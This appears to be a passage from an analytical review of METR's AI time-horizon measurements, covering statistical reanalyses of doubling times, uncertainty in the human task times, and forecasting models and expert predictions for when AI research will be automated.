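If every system has the same *b*, each system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so both trends must have the same doubling time. Their agreement then follows from the model and is not separate evidence that reliability is improving at that rate.

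Barry's summary of the remaining uncertainty lists the choice of tasks first. The published confidence intervals already account for that source of uncertainty but not for the others in this table.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 100% longer |
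| Leaving out public tasks | Mostly within 10%, but 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | Shorter for most recent systems |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter; 0–60% is possible | Perhaps 20% longer; 0–50% is possible |

Most of these changes would shorten the latest 50% horizons, but the revised estimates generally stay inside METR's intervals. This is only mildly reassuring because the intervals are wide.

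### Errors in the human times

Barry measured how noisy the human times are by comparing the times of people who had completed the same task. About 80% of individual attempt times fell within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. For tasks with both an expert's estimate and a later measurement, about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but the longest tasks rarely have several.

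Random errors of this kind bias the longest recorded task times upward, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Top scorers on an exam are, on average, a little lucky for the same reason. A system that solves half of these longest tasks therefore gets a horizon that is too long.

Barry estimated the size of this bias in two ways. The simpler one was to cap every recorded time at eight hours. This shortened recent 50% horizons by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of a few long tasks can't explain the high results. The other method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), was to add increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, record how the horizon changed, and extend the pattern backward to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the standard curve's estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The shared-slope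 curve's estimate changed by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two curves disagreed much less after the correction. This extrapolation is fragile, though. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

ErnestScribbler's adjustment moves the horizons in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look quicker than it is if many people tried and gave up. Accounting for failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

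Nobody has combined these corrections, and they partly offset each other. An estimated horizon of 12 hours could plausibly be 7 or 17 hours, before allowing for an unlucky choice of tasks. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

### Why the doubling time survives

A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose that the true human time for every task is *c* times the recorded time. On a logarithmic axis, this moves every success curve sideways by the same distance, so every horizon becomes *c* times as long. If the recorded horizon is *H* = *H*₀ · 2^(*m*/*D*) after *m* months, then the corrected one satisfies

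$$\log_2(cH) = \log_2 c + \log_2 H_0 + \frac{m}{D}$$

The correction shifts the whole trend line up or down by log₂ *c*. The slope is still 1/*D*, so the doubling time is still *D*. Even a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, which would make *c* 2.3, would move the line by only 1.2 doublings and a projected date by 1.2 doubling times.

The argument fails if the error grows with task length. Suppose the true time is *c t*^(1+*k*), where *t* is the recorded time and *k* is greater than zero. Long tasks then need a larger correction than short ones, and

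$$\log_2\left(cH^{1+k}\right) = \log_2 c + (1+k)\log_2 H_0 + (1+k)\frac{m}{D}$$

The slope is now (1 + *k*)/*D*, so the true doubling time is *D*/(1 + *k*). For example, suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as taking eight hours really take sixteen. The range from one minute to eight hours is then 8.9 doublings in recorded time and 9.9 in true time, so *k* is about 0.11. A recorded doubling time of 131 days would really be about 118 days.

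If stronger professionals were given the harder tasks, that would be an error of this kind. The recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, so true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

The way METR collected the times could have had a similar effect. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks when they weren't making progress, and had an incentive to do so, and that METR in effect stopped most attempts at about eight hours. Slow but successful attempts would therefore be missing mainly from the longest tasks. The bias that Barry describes exaggerates the longest times, which would instead mean that true growth is slower than estimated. Because these biases act in opposite directions, the direction of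 the net bias is unclear. The example above suggests that a moderate bias would change the doubling time by about 10%, which is less than METR's own interval allows for.

A change of definition can have a much larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with human reliability, so the horizon becomes the longest task length at which the AI succeeds more often than METR's human testers did. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

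The two rates can differ this much because the human success rate also falls with task length. Let the AI's log-odds of success be *a* − *b* log₂ *t* and the humans' be *a*ₕ − *b*ₕ log₂ *t*. The curves cross where

$$\log_2 t = \frac{a - a_h}{b - b_h}$$

The 50% horizon is at log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*. If the slopes stay fixed while *a* rises, the point where the AI and human curves cross moves *b*/(*b* − *b*ₕ) times as fast as the 50% horizon. A human curve 72% as steep as the AI's would shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. However, small errors shift the crossing point a lot when the curves are nearly parallel, and the human curve does not cleanly measure ability, because people could abandon a task. The 1.9 months is therefore a poor correction to METR's figure, but it does show that a doubling time is meaningful only when the quantity that doubles is defined.

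### Equally long tasks that are not equally hard

METR's formula predicts the same success rate on every task of a given length. Moss gave each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on a random deviation. Moss's method is item response theory, which Epoch AI also uses for its index, except that Moss uses human time to help set the difficulty scale.

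Tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was more than 20. Because of this variation, an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a task of that length picked at random.

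The marginal horizon is shorter at the 80% success level. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing a ten-minute task of average difficulty. If a third of ten-minute tasks are like that, a third are easier and give it a 95% chance, and a third are harder and give it a 35% chance, its success rate on a random ten-minute task is 70%. The harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it, because a success rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. At 50%, the rate can rise as far as it can fall, and the two definitions agree.

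METR published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstated what AI could do by roughly a factor of ten, because METR had in effect calculated the typical horizon.

Researchers who work on METR's analysis disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to all runs at each task length, including those on unusually hard tasks, so its result should already be closer to the marginal definition. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. Barry had also built a Bayesian model that used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long.

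Differences in how the two Bayesian models treat human completion times may explain part of the gap between them. Moss's model treated expert estimates the same way as measured times, while Barry's handled them separately. If an expert estimates ten minutes for a task that takes an hour, the task looks extremely hard for a ten-minute task, and Moss's model counts the expert's error as variation in difficulty. Moss found this explanation plausible but could not confirm it or rule it out without the individual human times. The factor of ten is therefore probably too pessimistic, but an 80% horizon still deserves much less trust than a 50% horizon for the same system.

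The dispute hardly affects the estimated growth rate. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's own estimate for systems released since 2023 is also 4.3 months. A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right, unlike a confidence interval. Moss warned that the 3.7 to 5.1 month interval was too narrow because the model treated the times humans needed for the tasks as known.

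### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Moss kept one of METR's assumptions, that average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested it on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from Barry's shared-slope curve and replaced the logarithm of human time with an unknown function *f*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the ability of one AI system and *β* is the slope that all the systems share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian modeled *f* as a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined together, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 systems share the same *f*, so results from every system help to determine its shape. Barry had also tried splines but fitted a separate one to each system, so each spline had much less data behind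 it.

Their other model adds the variation that Moss found. Each task has a hidden difficulty, and *f* gives only the average difficulty for tasks of that length. The model uses which AI systems solved the task, and how they did on related tasks, to estimate how far its difficulty is from that average. If weak systems often solve a two-hour task, for instance, its estimated difficulty is low for its length. Because repeated runs tend to give the same result, the model gives six successes by one system on one task less weight than successes on six different tasks.

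In both models, *f* is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the AI systems in the data, a task that takes a person 30 minutes was on average barely harder than one that takes 2 minutes. Where *f* is flat, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the 50% horizon. The system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than the one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length, although METR's chart shows almost two doublings between them.

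Nguyen and Fithian tested the new models on tasks not used to fit them. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Both new models had better average scores than the shared-slope curve in all twelve comparisons, which covered four scores under three ways of weighting the tasks.

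The improvement came mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and all the curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems. The flat stretch is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of jumps early in the trend, but not to revise the latest horizons.

The overall trend also appears in the ability scores from Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), more closely than the same model's own horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption may have led it to estimate a general ability on its tasks and label the result in minutes. If so, the steady rise is real, but the minutes are unreliable where *f* is flat.

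Whether a time horizon measures what readers take it to measure is a question of construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian give five questions for judging it, which apply to any benchmark that expresses AI ability through an outside label such as human time:

1. Do the tasks represent the real tasks that people care about?
2. Do one number for each AI's ability and one for each task's difficulty describe the results well, or would a more complicated model do much better?
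3. Does the label have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks and captures something worth knowing, and is its measurement good enough?
4. Does the label predict how hard tasks are for AI?
5. Does an equal step in the label mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Most published criticism of time horizons concerns the first three questions. Nguyen and Fithian assume the answers to those are yes and test the other two. On METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so the answer to the fifth question is no. The relationship also need not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where their data end. If difficulty levels off among week-long tasks, a modest improvement in AI could raise horizons sharply. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving. Standard checks on a straight-line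 model would not reveal either problem.

### Fourteen tasks

No reanalysis can add tasks to the data. In December 2025, shash42 objected that the horizons of that year's leading systems fell between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four hours, which helped keep its horizon at about an hour. Descriptions of the tasks were also public, and many tasks concerned cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers were already working hard to improve. A company could therefore raise its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

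By April 2026 the shortage had moved to longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that Opus 4.6 had succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes. These results are almost no help in determining whether its horizon is 5 hours or 66, so the total of 228 tasks greatly overstates the relevant evidence. The post also criticizes METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they overlap, although Claude was obviously more capable.

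LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the lack of long tasks was a "real problem" and that the suite could not accurately measure Opus 4.6. LawrenceC rejected the complaint about overlapping intervals because systems tested on the same tasks share most of the error. METR might need a better way to show this on the chart.

METR had already added some long tasks in January, and LawrenceC said that money alone would not produce many more. METR and Epoch AI had built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but these turned out to be less typical of the existing suite, and AI systems seem to have solved some of them while the set was still being developed. Another reply said that collecting the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. It suggested that METR might eventually be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times more productive, but not whether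 an AI system's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% when the public tasks are removed, and Barry traced most of that drop to four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5's success rates on these problems ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from 86% to 100%. The gain seems genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. Even so, a suite with fewer such problems would have given a much shorter horizon.

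The criticism is much less damaging to the claim that horizons have been growing. Each system's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability, and that limit has moved from seconds to hours since 2019. An unlucky set of two-hour tasks would distort the results for a few successive systems. The choice of tasks could produce six years of apparent growth only if tasks became steadily easier for their length all the way up the scale. The small sample is a serious problem for a doubling time estimated from the last year or two, because a few successive systems may make up most of the data.

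### The shape of the curve

Moss also compared four trends to see whether the data show exponential growth. In the linear trend, ability rises by the same amount each year, which means the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic trend allows growth in ability to speed up, the power law allows it to speed up or slow down, and the S-shaped trend levels off at a ceiling. Moss scored each model by the probability it assigned to results left out of the fitting. The scores were too close to favor any of the trends, and the models' predicted success rates were equally accurate.

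A simple example shows why a bend is hard to see. Suppose growth in the horizon accelerates over a 2.8-year period, roughly the length of the record since GPT-4 that Moss used. The doubling time falls from about six months at the start to a little over three at the end, and at the midpoint the horizon is doubling 2.8 times a year. The best straight line through this curve is never off by more than 0.3 doublings, or a factor of about 1.2 in the horizon, while METR's intervals for single systems often cover a factor of two in each direction. Three years after the period ends, however, the curve and the line differ by 5.5 doublings, or a factor of about 45.

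More runs on the same tasks would do little to reveal a bend of that size. Moss also tried a model in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. Adding the older systems did not single out one shape either, but it exposed a kink that none of the smooth curves fit well. The kink is one reason forecasters disagree about how much of the record to use.

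The four shapes imply very different projected dates, and only the exponential one has a constant doubling time. Quoting "4.3 months" therefore assumes exponential growth, although the measurements do not settle which shape is correct.

| Result | What happened when analysts changed the assumptions | How robust it is |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: horizons on METR's tasks have grown steadily | Growth remained under other curves, other treatments of human time and other models of difficulty | Robust for tasks like METR's |
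| Rate: the doubling time | Moved by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's variations; Moss got 4.3 months, the same as METR | Fairly robust, unless errors grow with task length or the definition changes |
| Level: a system's 50% horizon | Fell by up to 40% or rose by up to 47%; a systematic error in human times could move it by a factor of 2.3 | Rough, especially for the newest systems |
| 80% level: a system's 80% horizon | Ranged from about twice METR's figure to less than a tenth of it | Weak |
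| Trend shape: exponential or not | Four shapes fitted about equally well | Undetermined |

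## Forecasting models and expert panels: from a doubling time to a date

A projected date needs a starting level, a growth rate and a target. If the rate stays constant, the waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

$$W = D \cdot \log_2\frac{T}{H}$$

Here *D* is the doubling time, *T* is the target horizon and *H* is the current one. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9). At 3.6 months per doubling, a system with a one-month horizon would follow about 14 months later, in the spring of 2027. At 7 months per doubling, it would follow 27 months later, in the spring of 2028.

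METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the same sum has to be done with those values too.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

At the faster rate, uncertainty about the starting horizon alone spreads the projected date over 13 months. The choice between the two rates shifts the date by the same amount when the starting horizon is 12 hours. In general, if the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. If the doubling time is wrong by one month, the date moves by one month for each doubling left. The doubling time was therefore the main source of uncertainty in the 2025 projection by Kwa and colleagues, when a one-month horizon was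 eight doublings away, and it matters less as the target gets closer.

The two errors can also reinforce each other. If the suite happens to contain tasks the latest system is unusually good at, its estimated horizon will be too long and the trend line through that point too steep. Both errors make the projected date too early.

Later measurements can rule out some of the combinations. A 66-hour horizon in February and a doubling time of 3.6 months would have led to a one-month horizon by July 2026, but the systems in METR's November update had horizons of about a working week, or 40 hours. From there, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away, which would take roughly 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower.

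### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has changed. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Growth can also slow, and *METR Time Horizons* plotted a possible future in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no sign of such a slowdown so far.

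Growth may also be superexponential. Suppose the next doubling takes *D* months and every later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The wait for *n* doublings is then

$$W = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If *r* is below 1, the sum of the doubling times has a limit. With a first doubling of 7 months and *r* at 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and compares that case with a constant doubling time and with doublings that each take 10% longer than the last.

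| Target horizon | Doublings | Each 10% longer | Constant | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 31 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 71 months | 52 months | 38 months |
| 100 working years | 14.0 | 196 months | 98 months | 54 months |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the projected date for a one-month horizon, but it moves the date for a horizon of a century of work by almost 12 years. Moss found that several shapes fit the existing data about equally well. A projection a few doublings ahead is therefore much safer than one many doublings ahead from the same chart.

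There are reasons to expect a superexponential phase at some point. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa accepts as a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve would have to bend upward before then. Cotra argues more concretely that if long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

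Others expect growth to slow instead. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's 50% horizons and placed the latest systems on its middle stretch, where growth is roughly linear. Sixteen days after the paper appeared on 4 February, METR added Opus 4.6. Its horizon was more than six hours longer than that of Opus 4.5, which was itself less than two hours longer than that of GPT-5. The interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide to settle whether growth was slowing, but the week-long tasks in the November update make it hard to believe that growth had already passed its fastest point.

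A limited supply of computing power could still cause a slowdown. Kwa has suggested a scenario in which AI companies' computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year. If software efficiency keeps improving fivefold a year, the annual growth of the two combined would fall from 13-fold to about sixfold. If the horizon doubles each time this combined total grows by a fixed multiple, each doubling would then take 40% longer. This estimate leaves out any further delay from experiments that researchers could no longer run.

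The target may also lack a clear meaning. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. No METR task involves repeated exchanges with a person, so the question cannot be answered from these data. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date of a "one-year horizon" but expect quite different systems.

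### A sudden break in a trend

OpenAI's data on pretraining show how abruptly a rate can change. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely continuations.

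In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old rate. In January 2026, a forecaster with three years of steady data would have had no statistical reason to expect this acceleration.

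The break's implications for later dates depend on its cause. One explanation, from the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the gain from the accumulated research is temporary and the steep line should flatten. If AI systems are instead now speeding up the research, the line could stay steep or get steeper. The published data points fit both explanations equally well.

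Measurement problems are a smaller worry. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between early and late models, and that the company admits the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz still thinks the improvement is probably real.

Loss is also a poor guide to time horizons. Mowshowitz points out that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which horizons grew enormously. Those gains came from later stages of training, which loss does not capture. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise notes that loss is excellent for predicting how strong a model will be straight after pretraining but excludes the reinforcement learning that follows.

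The reverse has happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two broad capability measures, Epoch's index and METR's similar MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's proposed explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. METR says its note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a sevenfold change in one measure's rate does not justify dividing another measure's doubling time by seven.

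### The AI Futures Project's model

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time depends on the capability it is supposed to predict. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to represent this feedback loop. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms achieve the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a given amount of computing power provides ten times as much effective compute. An earlier forecast by Cotra also used effective compute and gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI. Later models by Tom Davidson and Epoch AI added the effect of automating research.

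The AI Futures Project's calculation runs as follows:

1. Project the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power in each future year.
2. Combine human labor, AI labor and computing for experiments into research output, which improves the software. Improvements get harder to find as they accumulate.
3. Multiply software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute.
4. Convert effective compute into a time horizon on coding tasks, and find the point at which the horizon is long enough for an "automated coder". A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using such a system for coding.
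5. Raise the share of coding that AI does as effective compute grows, and feed the extra labor back into step 2.
6. After the automated coder, let AI also improve in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, until it outdoes the best human researchers.

The forecasters give a range for each uncertain parameter. Each run of the model uses one set of values for its 33 parameters, with the uncertain ones drawn from these ranges, and repeated runs produce a spread of dates.

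The projected date depends most on an assumption in step 4. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor determines how the increase in effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon compares with the increase needed for the one before. At 1, every doubling needs the same multiple of effective compute, and below 1 the multiples shrink, so growth is superexponential. According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. As the table above shows, the horizon assumed for an automated coder is many doublings away, so small differences in the shape of the growth curve accumulate. The date still varies when the factor is exactly 1. One user of the model's website got 2035 with that setting and another got 2042, with different values for the remaining parameters.

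The group came to see this as a serious weakness, because it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. So in August 2026 they added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They gave uplift the most weight.

A simplified version of the uplift method applies the waiting-time formula to the speed-up that programmers get from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speed-up were 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, the wait would be 13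 months. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as about the lowest credible figure, the wait would be 44 months. A target speed-up is easier to define than a target time horizon, but the present speed-up is much harder to measure.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Three months later, the group predicted much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

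The main new evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They then projected the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
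| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simplified model of the feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on what Anthropic has published about itself or on staff reports, which the forecasters concede may be too optimistic. The last row depends entirely on the speed-up of 1.7. Even under the group's most aggressive assumptions, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the runs that match it means basing the forecast on a small share of the model's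 runs, in which all the factors that make AI progress fast occur together. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the projected date moved later.

The 1.7 is also uncertain. Applying the same 80% share to the ends of METR's range for the total acceleration, 1.3 and 3, puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Outsiders cannot check most of the basis for the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

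Another reading of the public data would undercut the forecast more directly. The blogger nostalgebraist breaks Epoch's index down by company in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, around the arrival of models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If Anthropic's acceleration came from the same change in training methods a year later, it is a step up to a new steady rate, and AI assistance need not explain it. METR's estimate of AI's share would then be much too high, though progress would still be twice as fast as before.

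Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that the group's headline combines. Davidson considers it fairly clear that, if METR is right, full automation of AI research is closer. Davidson finds the new evidence only moderately favorable to the second conclusion, that progress would then keep accelerating. This would require better AI to add enough research labor to produce still better AI at an increasing pace, with no additional computing power.

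Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modeling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They call their explanation of why the earlier model went wrong highly preliminary. Because the forecast moved this much in three months, it should have wide error bars.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Kwa wrote in February, has 8 parameters in place of 33 and does not use time horizons. It has two equations:

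$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad \log\frac{f}{1-f} = v\,\log\frac{CS}{E}$$

The left-hand equation gives the speed at which software efficiency *S* improves. *L* is human labor, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when *f* is 0.5 each of those gets twice the labor. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labor and computing power contribute, and the larger *β* is, the faster improvements become harder to find. The right-hand equation converts effective compute, *CS*, into automation. *E* is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how fast automation rises from there.

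The midpoints of Kwa's ranges give a rough date of autumn 2031 for AI being able to do 99% of research tasks. At those midpoints, AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, which is log-odds of −0.51. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year (fivefold from software multiplied by 2.6-fold from computing power), which adds about 0.9 to the log-odds each year at the middle value of 1/*v*. Reaching 99%, or log-odds of 4.6, therefore takes 5.7 years. The same calculation gives early 2029 and the spring of 2034 at the ends of Kwa's range for 1/*v*. The full simulation, which lets the growth rates change over time, has a median in 2032.

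Kwa chose several conservative assumptions. In the model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, horizons do not grow superexponentially, and no amount of progress on automated tasks can make up for a shortage of people on the others. Most simulations still produced 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

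That is stronger than the inputs justify. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses". Past data can't test the model either, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Leaving out time horizons removes the parameter that moved the other group's date by 22 years, but the model still assumes a shape for the S-curve that links effective compute to automation. The curve's parameter *v* and *β* are the two parameters that most influence the date. The simpler model's main advantage is that it makes the source of the disagreement easier to see.

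### How earlier forecasts have fared

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon any AI system would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, which Cotra raised because growth might have recently sped up.

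Each of these numbers implies a doubling time. The best system on METR's chart at the time was Opus 4.5, released in late November with a horizon of 4.8 hours. Reaching 24 hours in 13 months requires a doubling time of 5.6 months, and Cotra's 15 and 40 hours correspond to about 8 and 4.3 months. METR's later estimate of 3.6 months is shorter than any of these and would give a horizon of 59 hours by the end of December.

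By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if that could still be measured. Cotra had been told that a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by then was a bit high, but returned to that estimate and could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out such automation.

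The outcome so far, a working week of about 40 hours, lies between the two forecasts and right at Cotra's original 80th percentile. It is 0.7 doublings above the January median of 24 hours and 1.3 doublings below the March figure of 100 hours, so it is closer to the January forecast on that scale. But METR may not have measured the strongest system. Converting the index score of Claude Fable 5.2 gave a range of 57 to 228 hours, which would make the January forecast much too low and the March one about right. METR has also changed its tasks since Cotra made the prediction, so the forecasts can't be scored exactly.

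A forecaster whose 20–80% ranges are well calibrated should see one outcome in five land above them, so a result at the 80th percentile is not a failure. Only a long record can show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Cotra's miss is informative because others missed in the same direction in the same year, including the AI Futures Project with its 4%.

Forecast errors have not always run in the same direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, the best system that month, reached a little over two hours. The estimated doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, so growth had sped up, but without the suggested jump to eight hours. Shifting a forecast to correct for the latest surprise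 is therefore risky, and widening its range is a better response.

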